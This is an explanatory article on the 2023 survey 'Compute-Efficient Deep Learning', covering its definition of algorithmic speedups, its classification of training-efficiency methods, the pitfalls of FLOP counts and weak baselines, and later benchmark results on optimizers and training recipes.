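# "Compute-Efficient Deep Learning": the 2023 survey by Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock

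## What the survey set out to do, and how it defines and measures a speedup

*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2023), by Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, surveys ways to train neural networks in less time. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Training sets these values by repeatedly feeding examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce them. The survey covers changes to the arithmetic of training, such as a smaller network, a different choice of training examples or a better rule for adjusting the parameters. It leaves out faster chips and better code for the same arithmetic, which also shorten training. The *training recipe* is everything that determines a training run apart from the hardware and the quality of the code (model, data, objective, optimizer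 and schedule). An *algorithmic speedup* is a reduction in the time needed to reach a given model quality, achieved by changing the recipe.

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the manuscript in October 2022 and published the 77-page survey in March 2023. Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and Davis Blalock worked at MosaicML, a start-up that sold tools for cheaper training. Kailkhura led the design of the classification, which sorts over 200 papers by five kinds of action. Bartoldson led the literature review, and Blalock ran all the experiments. For full training runs, he used methods from Composer, MosaicML's software library, and recipes MosaicML had published, so his employer had a commercial interest in the methods he tested.

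Bartoldson and colleagues cover training but not inference, the use of a finished model. They also exclude hardware and compute kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations on a chip. They keep to methods that apply to images and language, and aim to show trends rather than list every method.

Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock wrote the survey because training was becoming expensive and the research on making it cheaper was hard to compare. Papers measured efficiency in different units, and the ranking of methods depended on the unit. Many papers also tested their methods on narrow or poorly described setups. The introduction cites a cost of $1.65 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and extrapolates that if trends continued, the largest training run of 2026 would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States.

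Both figures come from *AI and Compute* (2022), a policy paper by Lohn and Musser from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The GPT-3 figure assumes chips running at full speed throughout, and Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth. For the extrapolation, they extended the growth in compute used by record-setting models since 2012, a doubling every 3.4 months, and priced that compute at Google's cloud rates. On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By June 2026, four and a half years later, compute would have doubled almost sixteen more times, a factor of about 60,000, bringing the cost to some $27 trillion. Lohn and Musser offered this as proof that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest. The survey repeats the figure in its introduction without mentioning that conclusion,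 although it describes such a cost as infeasible in an appendix.

The trend in training costs did break. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure behind it in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a running record of the industry kept by the research group Epoch AI. That is close to $40 billion a year for everything the company runs, and any one training run accounts for only part of it. The yearly total is a little over a tenth of one percent of the US economy, which the consultancy RSM puts at $30 trillion. Even at a thousandth of the extrapolated price, training is expensive enough to be worth making cheaper.

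### The training iteration

Training proceeds in iterations, each of which runs through the same steps:

1. The computer loads a *batch*, a small subset of the training data, from storage into main memory. Its central processor (CPU) prepares the batch, which for photographs means decompressing the files and often altering them at random to add variety.
2. The batch moves to an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), for the *forward pass*. The GPU applies the network's layers in order and produces an output. It keeps many of the intermediate results, the *activations*, because the backward pass needs them.
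3. In the *backward pass* the GPU works through the layers in reverse. It uses the chain rule of calculus to find the *gradient*, which gives, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed.
4. The *optimizer*, the rule for adjusting parameters, combines the gradient with its own records from earlier iterations and with the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. It then updates the parameters.

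If iteration i takes time Tᵢ and the run needs n iterations, the total training time is the sum

T_total = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

A recipe can therefore save time by needing fewer iterations or by making them shorter, but a gain in one can be outweighed by a loss in the other. If a new optimizer needs 30% fewer iterations but makes each one 50% slower, training takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as before, or 5% longer. With 30% fewer iterations, each can take up to about 43% longer (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) before the time saved is gone. Similarly, a method that halves the time per iteration but needs 2.2 times as many iterations takes 10% longer overall, since 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1.

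The formula is a sum rather than a product because iterations can take different amounts of time. For example, a recipe might train on small images first and large ones later. If the first half of the iterations each take half the usual time and n stays the same, the total time falls to three quarters of the original.

### The (ε, δ)-speedup

A faster run is of little use if it produces a worse model, so the formal definition tracks time and quality together. Let a baseline recipe R reach model quality Q in time T, and let a changed recipe R′ reach quality Q′ in time T′. The change is an (ε, δ)-speedup, where

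ε = T / T′, with ε > 1, and δ = (Q′ − Q) / Q.

If a baseline trains an image classifier to 80% accuracy in 10 hours, and a changed recipe reaches 78% in 8 hours, then ε = 10/8 = 1.25 and δ = (78 − 80)/80 = −0.025. An ε of 1.25 means that training takes 20% less time, not 25%, because the new time is 1/1.25 of the old. The δ of −0.025 corresponds to a loss of two percentage points, not 2.5, because δ is relative to the baseline's quality.

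If the new recipe had reached at least 80% in its 8 hours, δ would be zero or positive. Bartoldson and colleagues call such a recipe strictly better than the baseline because it saves time without losing quality. When δ is negative, the change is a trade-off, and the aim becomes a Pareto-optimal recipe, one that no alternative can beat on time or quality without doing worse on the other. Several recipes can be Pareto-optimal at once. One that reaches 77% in 7 hours (ε ≈ 1.43, δ ≈ −0.04) is neither better nor worse than the one that reaches 78% in 8, and the choice between them depends on how much saving an hour matters. ε and δ also don't show what the old recipe would have achieved if it had been planned for 8 hours. It might have reached 79%, beating the new recipe's 78%, so Bartoldson and colleagues later ask for whole trade-off curves.

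The definition assumes that a higher Q is better. That holds for accuracy, but researchers often judge language models by their loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. If the baseline ends at a loss of 3.00 and the new recipe at 2.94, then δ = −0.02, and the rule as written would class a clear improvement as a trade-off. Anyone who applies the rule to a loss has to reverse the sign of δ.

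The choice of quality measure also affects the size of δ. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% gives δ = +0.025. The same two results written as error rates, 20% and 18%, give δ = −0.10, which is four times as large and has the opposite sign. Values of δ from different papers are comparable only when the papers measure quality in the same way.

### Six measures of efficiency

"Compute-Efficient Deep Learning" defines a speedup in terms of time, but notes that the definition extends to other measures. It considers six measures, each with a flaw serious enough to make it misleading.

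| Measure | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Easy to measure; proportional to cost on rented hardware | Depends on the exact hardware and software |
| FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations) | Needs no reference to any hardware | Has no universal definition; ignores memory access, communication and how fully the chip is in use |
| Number of parameters | Needs no reference to any hardware; indicates the memory that the model and optimizer take up | Stays the same when larger images or longer texts add work |
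| Electricity | Does not depend on place or time of day; chips report their own power use | Depends on the hardware; operators can trade power against speed |
| Carbon emissions | Bears directly on environmental harm | Varies with the local grid and the hour; a full account includes the hardware's life cycle |
| Operand sizes (the amount of data that operations read and write) | Needs no reference to any hardware; reflects the demand on memory | Falls when software merges operations; predicts time only roughly |

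Time is closest to what a user of these methods wants to save, but it depends on the hardware. The same recipe can take ten hours in one laboratory and six in another, so comparing times from two papers may only compare their machines. FLOPs avoid this problem because anyone can count them from the description of the network. Blalock used microbenchmarks, which are short timings of isolated pieces of a computation, to test whether FLOPs can stand in for time.

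### Where FLOPs and time part ways

The main tests ran on an A100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Blalock first timed single operations, in five trials of ten executions each. One operation was multiplying square matrices, first in the ordinary way and then with one matrix *factorized*, meaning replaced by the product of two thinner ones. Replacing an n × n matrix with an n × r and an r × n matrix changes the number of multiplications from n³ to 2n²r, which is fewer when r is less than half of n. For matrices about 4,096 wide or larger, time was proportional to FLOPs. For small matrices, time hardly depended on FLOPs, and some products with fewer FLOPs took longer. Time also depended on the kind of operation. Normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range, could take ten times as long as another operation with the same FLOP count.

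The second test ran a whole network, the standard image classifier ResNet-50, on a batch of 128 images. Factorizing its convolutions and linear layers, which do most of the multiplying, cut the FLOPs significantly but raised the running time. Removing batch normalization barely changed the FLOPs but cut the time significantly. Choosing the network with the fewest FLOPs would therefore have meant choosing the slowest. The number of parameters was similarly misleading. Ranking the variants by operand size gave the right order, but operand size still did not predict the times reliably.

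The explanation is mostly memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can move data between its memory and its computing units. A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them, and then write the result back. Bartoldson and colleagues list peak figures for an A100 of 156 trillion multiply-adds a second on half-precision numbers (the two-byte format used in these tests) and 1.56 trillion bytes moved a second. At those rates, it can do about 200 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one number. An operation that does fewer multiply-adds than that per number moved leaves the computing units idle part of the time.

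Large matrix products easily exceed this threshold. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds and moves at least 3n² numbers (two matrices in and one out), or at most n/3 multiply-adds per number moved. That is about 1,365 at n = 4,096, but only about 85 at n = 256. Batch normalization does only a few operations on each activation, so it spends nearly all its time moving data, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Factorization fails on ResNet-50 for a related reason. Replacing one layer with two thin ones produces an extra intermediate result that the GPU must write out and read back. The GPU must also launch two operations instead of one, each with a fixed overhead.

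Blalock repeated the measurements on a server with 64 CPU cores, and also measured two newer image networks, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, on both machines. FLOPs again predicted time poorly in some cases, and the amount of data moved predicted it better, though imperfectly. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one chip or one network.

The result still applies more to running networks than to training them, because Blalock timed only the forward pass. That leaves out the backward pass (usually longer), the optimizer's update and data loading. The tests also did not hold accuracy constant. A ResNet-50 with factorized layers or without batch normalization may well classify less accurately, and the experiments do not measure the difference. Because δ is unknown and most of the iteration is untimed, none of these changes counts as a speedup under the survey's definition. The timings do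 show that a change can lower FLOPs and still make the computation take longer.

How much this matters depends on the operations a model performs. Large language models do much of their arithmetic in products of matrices thousands of entries wide, the range in which Blalock found time proportional to FLOPs. On a fixed chip, the FLOP count should therefore predict their running time better than it did ResNet-50's. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock advise reporting several measures and keeping hardware and software the same across a comparison. They consider none of the counts accurate enough to replace measuring time directly.

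## How the survey classifies speedup methods, and when each one pays

Bartoldson and colleagues classify speedup methods by which component of training each method changes, how it changes that component, and when and based on what information it makes the change. A training run usually loses time at a particular point, such as GPU arithmetic or image loading, so someone who knows where the delay is can use the classification to look for methods that act there.

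The components are the function (the model itself), the data and the optimization, and each has two parts. The function consists of the parameters and the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect. The data consist of the training examples and the *derived data* computed from them during training, such as activations and gradients. The optimization consists of the objective, meaning the quantity training tries to minimize, and the algorithm that minimizes it. The algorithm includes the parameters' starting values, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule.

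The survey names five actions, and they differ in whether they mainly shorten the iterations (Tᵢ) or reduce their number (n).

| Action | What it does to the component | Mainly reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Takes part of it away | Tᵢ | Selective-Backprop |
| Restrict | Narrows the values it can take | Tᵢ, sometimes n | Mixed-precision training |
| Reorder | Changes when or where its parts come into use | Tᵢ or n | Progressive growth |
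| Replace | Swaps it for something else | Tᵢ or n | AdamW |
| Retrofit | Adds to it | n | Switch Transformer |

A *static* method makes its change once, before training begins, and a *dynamic* method makes changes during training. Either can be based on the designers' expertise or on something learned from this run or earlier ones. For example, an expert might fix a learning rate at the start or plan a schedule for lowering it, and a regression model could predict good values for either. Learned methods often preserve quality better, but the learning takes time. Raju and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to choose which examples to keep during training. According to the survey, this was only slightly more accurate than choosing at random, which was faster.

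### One method for each action

Selective-Backprop removes gradient computations. Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, started from the observation that a partly trained network already classifies many examples correctly and learns little from them. Their method has three steps:

1. The GPU runs the forward pass on each example to find its loss.
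2. The program finds where that loss ranks among recent losses, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and raises the fraction to a power β. The result is the probability of keeping the example. With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance and one at the 30th percentile a 9% chance, and on average a third of the examples stay.
3. The kept examples accumulate until they fill a batch. Only then does the GPU run the backward pass and update the parameters.

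The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so skipping it saves a lot of time, but selecting examples needs a forward pass of its own. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) gives the compute for selecting m examples out of M and training on them as M/3 + m, compared with M for training on all of them. Keeping a third gives a speedup of 1.5, and keeping half gives 1.2. This fits the speedups Jiang and colleagues measured on two collections of small photographs, which were 1.2 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, where they kept a third, and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where they kept half.

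The survey gives the speedup as 3.5, with some loss of accuracy, and names three datasets. The 3.5 comes from only one of them, SVHN, which has about 600,000 images of house-number digits. It is the speedup in getting within 40% of ordinary training's final error, and stricter targets gave 3.4. Jiang and colleagues kept a quarter of the SVHN examples, which by the cost formula explains a speedup of only about 1.7. The rest must come from reaching the target in fewer passes through the data, which is plausible for a dataset with so many similar images. Given enough time, ordinary training still reached the lower error.

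Mixed-precision training restricts the numbers in the computation to a coarser set of values. It stores most of them in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the memory traffic and allows faster arithmetic on GPUs that support it. The difficulty is that the 16-bit format rounds very small values to zero, including many gradients. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, took three precautions:

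- They kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. Near 1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it unchanged. The master copy accumulates such updates. Without it, a Mandarin speech-recognition model suffered an 80% relative loss of accuracy.
- They multiplied the loss by a constant before the backward pass. By the chain rule this enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and the program divides the factor out before the update. One object detector failed to train without this step, and a factor of 8 was enough to fix it.
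- They added up the products in matrix multiplications in 32 bits.

With mixed-precision training, ResNet-50 reached 76.04% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, compared with 75.92% in full precision. Individual operations ran two to six times faster when limited by memory bandwidth or arithmetic, but gained less when limited by latency, the fixed delay in an operation. Narang and colleagues left the speed of whole training runs to later work.

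Progressive growth reorders training so that the steps that need the least compute come first. Progressive stacking, a method for the language model BERT, starts with a quarter of the layers. It then stacks copies of them on top to reach half the final depth, and later doubles the depth again. The three stages originally divided the training steps in the ratio 5:7:28, according to *Efficient Training of Large Vision Models via Advanced Automated Progressive Learning* (2024). If the time per step is proportional to depth, training takes (5 × ¼ + 7 × ½ + 28) / 40 ≈ 0.82 of the usual time, a speedup of about 1.2, as long as the total number of steps doesn't have to rise.

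AutoProg automatically chooses how to grow a vision transformer, a network that applies the transformer architecture used in most language models to images. It trains a small version of the network, expands it into a larger one that contains candidates of several sizes, trains a sample of these and continues with the best. Bartoldson and colleagues report that it sped up training on ImageNet by 40–85% without losing accuracy. A 2024 follow-up reports a 40.7% speedup for the small vision transformer DeiT-S. But DeiT-S failed to converge when AutoProg was combined with a technique from another progressive method that adapts the strength of regularization (measures against overfitting) during training, so a speedup method that helps one training recipe can make another fail.

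AdamW is a replacement for an earlier optimizer, Adam. Plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to all parameters. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that parameters with small gradients still move. A problem arises with *weight decay*, a steady pull of the parameters toward zero that helps against overfitting. Programmers used to add this pull to the gradient, and Adam then divided it along with everything else, which weakened it for parameters with large gradients. AdamW applies the pull separately. Leaving out some minor corrections, its update is

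w ← w − η (m / √v + λw),

where w is the parameter, η the learning rate, m a running average of its gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, and λ the strength of the decay. The change adds almost no work to an iteration, so any speedup has to come from needing fewer of them. Bartoldson and colleagues give no figure for it, though they note its common use in training large models.

A Switch Transformer retrofits extra parameters. Some layers have many alternative blocks of parameters, called *experts*, instead of one. A small router scores the experts for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) and sends the token to the one with the highest score. An extra term in the training objective encourages the router to spread the tokens evenly. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021)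 reported training up to seven times as fast as Google's T5-Base and T5-Large models with the same computing resources, and four times as fast as the larger T5-XXL. The survey repeats the sevenfold figure but omits the "up to". The method needs extra memory to hold the idle experts and extra communication to send tokens to experts on other chips.

### What large runs use now, and which categories are nearly empty

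A recent large training run still uses some of these ideas. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. Most of Beam's layers have 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active for each token. The optimizer, AdamC, keeps weight decay separate from the gradient, as AdamW does.

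Beam also used mixed precision, with 32-bit master copies and a newer 16-bit format, bfloat16. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, bfloat16 covers the same range of magnitudes as 32-bit numbers, so the loss doesn't need to be scaled. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training runs on a trillion tokens in an 8-bit format. They did slightly worse than bfloat16 on loss but better on most tests of ability. Those runs used Muon, an optimizer that works on each parameter matrix as a whole, and kept AdamW for some of the remaining parameters.

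The account of Beam's pretraining recipe mentions neither Selective-Backprop nor growing the network, but it does describe related methods. Reflection selected data before training, using filters and classifiers to cut the deduplicated web text, excluding the non-English part, from 52.7 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. Matching the results of its English quality classifier with a widely used open one would have taken about 1.35 times the compute. A classifier scores each document once, whereas Selective-Backprop runs a forward pass nearly every time an example comes up. Reflection also trained Beam on sequences of 16,384 tokens before extending its range to a million in a later stage. This resembles progressive resizing, which trains image models on small pictures first and then on larger ones.

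Six parts and five actions make 30 combinations, and Bartoldson and colleagues found some of them nearly empty:

- Restricting the architecture had one entry, *weight tying*, in which a language model uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the output. Beam leaves the two matrices separate.
- Restricting the objective also had one entry, a loss function that limits how sharply the loss can change.
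- Reordering the objective had two entries, and reordering derived data had very few.

Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock suggest that such gaps may be either opportunities or signs of difficulty, and the count alone can't show which. At least one gap seems to result only from how the survey labels methods. The survey calls static, expertise-based replacement of the training algorithm "unexplored", yet its table of examples lists a fixed learning rate chosen by experts under that heading. An engineer who picks AdamW before a run is arguably doing the same thing.

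### Methods that fit the scheme badly

Bartoldson and colleagues say openly that their categories overlap and do not cover everything. Linear attention is a good example. In a transformer, *attention* compares every token with every other. For N tokens, it multiplies two N × d matrices, Q and K, to get an N × N table of comparisons, applies a normalizing function called softmax, and multiplies the result by a third matrix, V. The work therefore grows with N². Linear attention replaces the softmax with a function φ that acts on Q and K separately, which makes it possible to move the brackets:

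(φ(Q) φ(K)ᵀ) V = φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀ V).

The left side takes 2N²d multiplications. If φ keeps the matrices the same size, the right side takes 2Nd², which is fewer by a factor of N/d. With 16,384 tokens and d = 128, that is a factor of 128.

The survey files this under replacing derived data, because the N × N table consists of activations, but notes that it could also count as a change of architecture. It files FNet, which swaps attention for a Fourier transform, under replacing the architecture. Linformer, which compresses the table, counts as restricting derived data, and methods that skip parts of the table count as removing derived data. Readers looking for ways to speed up attention therefore have to search four categories, which is inconvenient but only a minor problem in a scheme meant for browsing.

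Two other entries conflict with the definition of an algorithmic speedup itself, because neither changes what the network learns, apart from rounding. The survey lists the channels-last memory format under reordering derived data. This format stores all the values for one pixel side by side instead of one channel at a time, which lets GPUs carry out convolutions more efficiently. The survey also cites FlashAttention in this category, which computes exact attention in small blocks so that the GPU never has to write the whole N × N table to its main memory.

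Both entries therefore improve the code for the same recipe, a kind of speedup that Bartoldson and colleagues otherwise leave out. Including them makes sense in a guide for practitioners, and Beam's training used FlashAttention-4, a later version of FlashAttention. Anyone using the survey to separate progress in algorithms from progress in software would need to exclude both.

### Why a method helps only at the bottleneck

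The stages of an iteration can overlap, since the CPU can prepare one batch while the GPU works on another. With perfect overlap, an iteration takes as long as its slowest stage:

Tᵢ ≈ max(loading time, GPU time, communication time).

Speeding up any other stage then saves nothing.

Training times can be misleading when data loading is the bottleneck. Blalock timed ResNets of 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on ImageNet. ResNet-18 was much less accurate than ResNet-34 but seemed hardly faster, because the data loader could not supply images fast enough for the smaller network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loading a batch takes 50 milliseconds, while the GPU needs 55 for ResNet-34 and 30 for ResNet-18. If loading and computation overlap, the iterations take 55 and 50 milliseconds, a difference of 9%, although the smaller network needs 45% less GPU time. Blalock had used a fast loading library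 with carefully tuned settings, so Bartoldson and colleagues suspect that this problem affects most published results for small image models even more.

In that situation mixed precision would not make ResNet-18 train any faster. Simpler preprocessing or smaller images would help, and so might a retrofit. The GPU in the example is idle for 20 milliseconds per iteration. A larger model, or an optimizer that does more computation per step, could use that time without making each iteration longer, and reduce the number of iterations. Another option is *data echoing*, which trains on the same batch several times while the next one loads.

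Communication can cause much longer waits. The survey lists the peak rates of common hardware and calculates that an A100 GPU could do 249,600 multiply-adds in the time a 10-gigabit network takes to send one 16-bit number. Dividing the peak rates in the same way gives the other rows below.

| Path the data take | Peak rate (billion bytes per second) | Possible multiply-adds per 16-bit number moved |
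|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1,560 | 200 |
| NVLink, between GPUs in one machine | 300 | 1,040 |
| 800-gigabit network between machines | 100 | 3,120 |
| PCIe connection between CPU and GPU | 32 | 9,750 |
| Solid-state drive | 7 | about 44,600 |
| 10-gigabit network between machines | 1.25 | 249,600 |

These ratios matter when several machines share the work on a batch, because the machines have to exchange a gradient for every parameter in each iteration. Training an ordinary language model takes about three multiply-adds per parameter for each token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each machine has one GPU running at peak speed, and gradients cross the network once as 16-bit numbers, the GPU would have to process about 83,000 tokens per iteration on the 10-gigabit network before its arithmetic took as long as the exchange. On the 800-gigabit network, it would need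 about 1,000. With fewer tokens than that, a method that cuts arithmetic leaves the GPU idle for longer.

The remedies are to use larger batches, which increases the arithmetic done per exchange, and to restrict the gradients. One-bit SGD, for example, sends a single bit in place of each 32-bit gradient value and adds the accumulated rounding error to the next gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that such compression may not be worth the trouble.

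If the GPU's memory bandwidth is the limit, as in the survey's ResNet-50 timings, the methods that help are those that move less data. Storing activations in 16 bits does this. So does removing normalization layers, if other changes keep training stable.

Normalization also slowed Beam's pretraining, though indirectly. The pretraining ran on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs at 21% of their peak arithmetic rate. Reflection AI found that the normalization code occupied so many of each GPU's processing units that it delayed communication between GPUs. Switching to another implementation cut the time per step by 10% without changing the training recipe, and the FLOP count stayed almost the same.

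## How to compare speedup methods fairly, and what later tests found

Even a method that acts on the right bottleneck can turn out to save nothing, because its apparent gain depends on the *baseline*, the training recipe it is compared with. Bartoldson and colleagues write that published papers rarely compare speedups satisfactorily. They propose seven rules, each of which prevents a particular error:

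1. State the goal. A paper should name the class of problems its method is for, such as classifying photographs. Otherwise readers may take a narrow result for a general one.
2. Report the setup, including the *hyperparameters*, which are settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate. Hold them constant as far as possible. Otherwise a better learning rate can pass for a better method.
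3. Use the same hardware and software for every method. Both affect training time, and the same network can even reach different accuracies in two software libraries.
4. Show the *trade-off curve*, the best quality a method reaches at each training time, next to the curves of its rivals. This takes at least three operating points, and ideally three pairs of dataset and architecture. A single point can hide a method's losses everywhere else.
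5. Include simple, strong baselines, such as a shorter run or a smaller model. A method can beat the full-length recipe on time and still lose to these.
6. Account for other speedup methods already in the recipe. Otherwise a paper that starts from a better recipe than its predecessors may credit its own method with the difference.
7. Repeat runs with different random seeds and report the spread, since luck can look like a small gain. Extra points on the trade-off curve can replace the repeats.

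### Why a shorter run is a strong baseline

The fifth rule is based on an experiment by Blalock. He trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with speedup methods from the Composer library, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. All but one of these methods had been part of the winning entry in the 2022 open division of MLPerf, an industry contest in training speed, so they had more evidence behind them than most.

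Training for fewer *epochs* (passes through the dataset) gave a better trade-off between time and accuracy than nearly all the methods. Stopping a long run early did far worse. The smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also beat some methods at some settings. Selective-Backprop could make training slower.

A short run and an interrupted long run can do the same number of iterations in the same time, but they differ in their *learning-rate schedule*, the planned change in the learning rate over a run. A typical schedule starts with large steps, which make fast progress but keep overshooting the best parameter values. It ends with very small steps that let the network settle. Much of the final quality comes from this last phase, which an interrupted run never reaches. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that quality suffers unless a run completes at least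 80% of its schedule. Quality was best when the run and the schedule ended together.

An invented example shows how an unfinished schedule can produce a false speedup. Suppose a baseline trains a classifier for 90 epochs in 10 hours and reaches 77.0% accuracy. A new method skips part of the work in each iteration, finishes the same 90 epochs in 6 hours and reaches 76.5%. By the survey's definition, ε = 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and δ ≈ −0.006, which is a 1.67x speedup with almost no loss of accuracy. A plot of accuracy against time favors the new method even more, because after 6 hours the baseline's learning rate is still high and its accuracy is only 70%.

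Now suppose the experimenter plans a 6-hour run for the baseline too. The baseline completes its schedule of 54 epochs in that time and reaches 76.6% accuracy. The new method takes as long and is slightly less accurate, so it gives no speedup. A fair figure would be the time a baseline run with a completed schedule needs to match the new method's accuracy, divided by the new method's time. Here that ratio is slightly less than 1.

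Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-50 experiment only that simple baselines can beat the tested methods, not that they always will. Blalock took the methods' hyperparameters from MosaicML's recipes where he could and otherwise did his best to make up similar values, so better values might have changed the result. The strongest baseline also depends on the task. For a model a thousand times larger that sees its data only once, they expect shrinking the model to work better than cutting the training time further.

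"Compute-Efficient Deep Learning" also compares whole recipes for ResNet-50, using MosaicML's published results for runs of different lengths. Combining several methods gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and training time than the best results from any single method, but no combination was best at every length. Two of the recipes, "Medium" and "Hot", differed only in their regularization methods, which lowered accuracy in short runs and raised it in long ones. Testing those methods at only one length would have been misleading about other lengths.

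### Fixed time budgets for language models

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested six methods on two small language models, T5-Base and a version of BERT with 120 million parameters. They gave every method the same training budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours, tuned its hyperparameters and set the learning-rate schedule to end when the budget ran out. To make times comparable across machines, they calculated each run's time by multiplying its number of iterations by the time one iteration took on a reference machine. They found that the original papers on four of the methods (progressive stacking, layer dropping, Selective-Backprop and the optimizer Sophia) included comparisons with a baseline that had not finished its learning-rate schedule.

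After 24 hours of training, none of the six clearly beat the baseline on later language tasks. Selective-Backprop scored 77.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 78.3 for the baseline. After 6 hours it was further behind, at 75.3 compared with 77.1. Its extra forward passes don't explain why it didn't beat the baseline, because the baseline still matched it when Kaddour and colleagues didn't count that computation.

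Progressive stacking, which starts with a shallow network and deepens it, did best. Its GLUE score after 24 hours was 1.1 points above the baseline's, but the baseline's own three runs had a standard deviation of 1.1. The T5 results, measured by how closely the model's answers matched reference answers, depended heavily on the budget:

| Training time | Baseline | Progressive stacking |
|---|---|---|
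| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Stacking scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12, a speedup of more than 2x. By 24 hours the gain had disappeared. Either result alone would have been misleading, which supports the survey's fourth rule. These were single-GPU runs of at most a day, so they are weak evidence about large-scale training.

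### Gains that survive a fair test

Bartoldson and colleagues end their survey by calling for a leaderboard that compares speedup methods fairly, and they point to a project at the industry consortium MLCommons that became the AlgoPerf benchmark. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the benchmark's first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Entrants could change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the selection of data, but not the model. Each algorithm had to reach a set quality as fast as possible on eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation, using the same eight V100 GPUs.

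The competition had two tracks. In the external-tuning track, the organizers tried five hyperparameter settings per task, drawn from a range the entrants supplied, and counted only the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median. In the self-tuning track, the organizers did no tuning, and any time an algorithm spent searching for good settings counted as part of its time.

Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track. On average it trained about 28% faster than the baseline, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. Unlike AdamW, Shampoo transforms the gradient of a whole parameter matrix at once, which takes more computation per step. The competition measured running time, so the 28% accounts for that extra work. The gain varied widely between tasks. Shampoo cut a vision transformer's training time by more than half, but a translation model's by only 7%. Five of the ten entries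 on this track's leaderboard beat the baseline. In the self-tuning track, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of the self-tuning track with 13 submissions and nine tasks. A revised Schedule-Free AdamW came first. A version of AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a slower running average of past gradients to AdamW, came second. This version phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were so much shorter that the average was hardly used, so the submission was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another version that did use the slow average came twelfth.

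The same study shows how much a ranking can depend on tuning. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW and scored them by speed, where a score of 1 means reaching the target exactly at the time limit. With the best setting for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one setting for all nine tasks, Muon fell to 0.93, slightly below NAdamW's 0.99. Anyone ranking the two therefore has to state how much tuning each received.

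Software also affected scores, though less. Moving Muon to another software library and dividing its matrix calculations among the GPUs raised its leaderboard score from 0.28 to 0.31. Better hyperparameters then raised it to 0.42.

### Whether the gains shrink as models grow

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers with AdamW on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned all eleven by the same procedure, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping each change that lowered the loss enough, until no further change did. For the largest models, they extrapolated the settings from smaller ones. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training data and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the loss of each other optimizer.

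Wen and colleagues found that the best speedup over AdamW was 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1x at 1.2 billion. Earlier papers had often claimed 2x. They attribute many of those claims to weak baselines. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 0.1-billion-parameter model. They also saw loss curves cross as the learning rate fell, so a comparison partway through training could give the wrong winner.

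Even the 1.1x speedup may overstate the saving, because it is measured in tokens rather than time. Optimizers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon, can lengthen each step by almost 10% even when implemented carefully, which would cancel nearly all the gain.

The survey's second rule, to hold hyperparameters constant, also needs to change when the method under test is an optimizer. It is fairer to tune each optimizer with equal effort than to give them all the same settings. Wen and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using the same value for both would handicap at least one of them.

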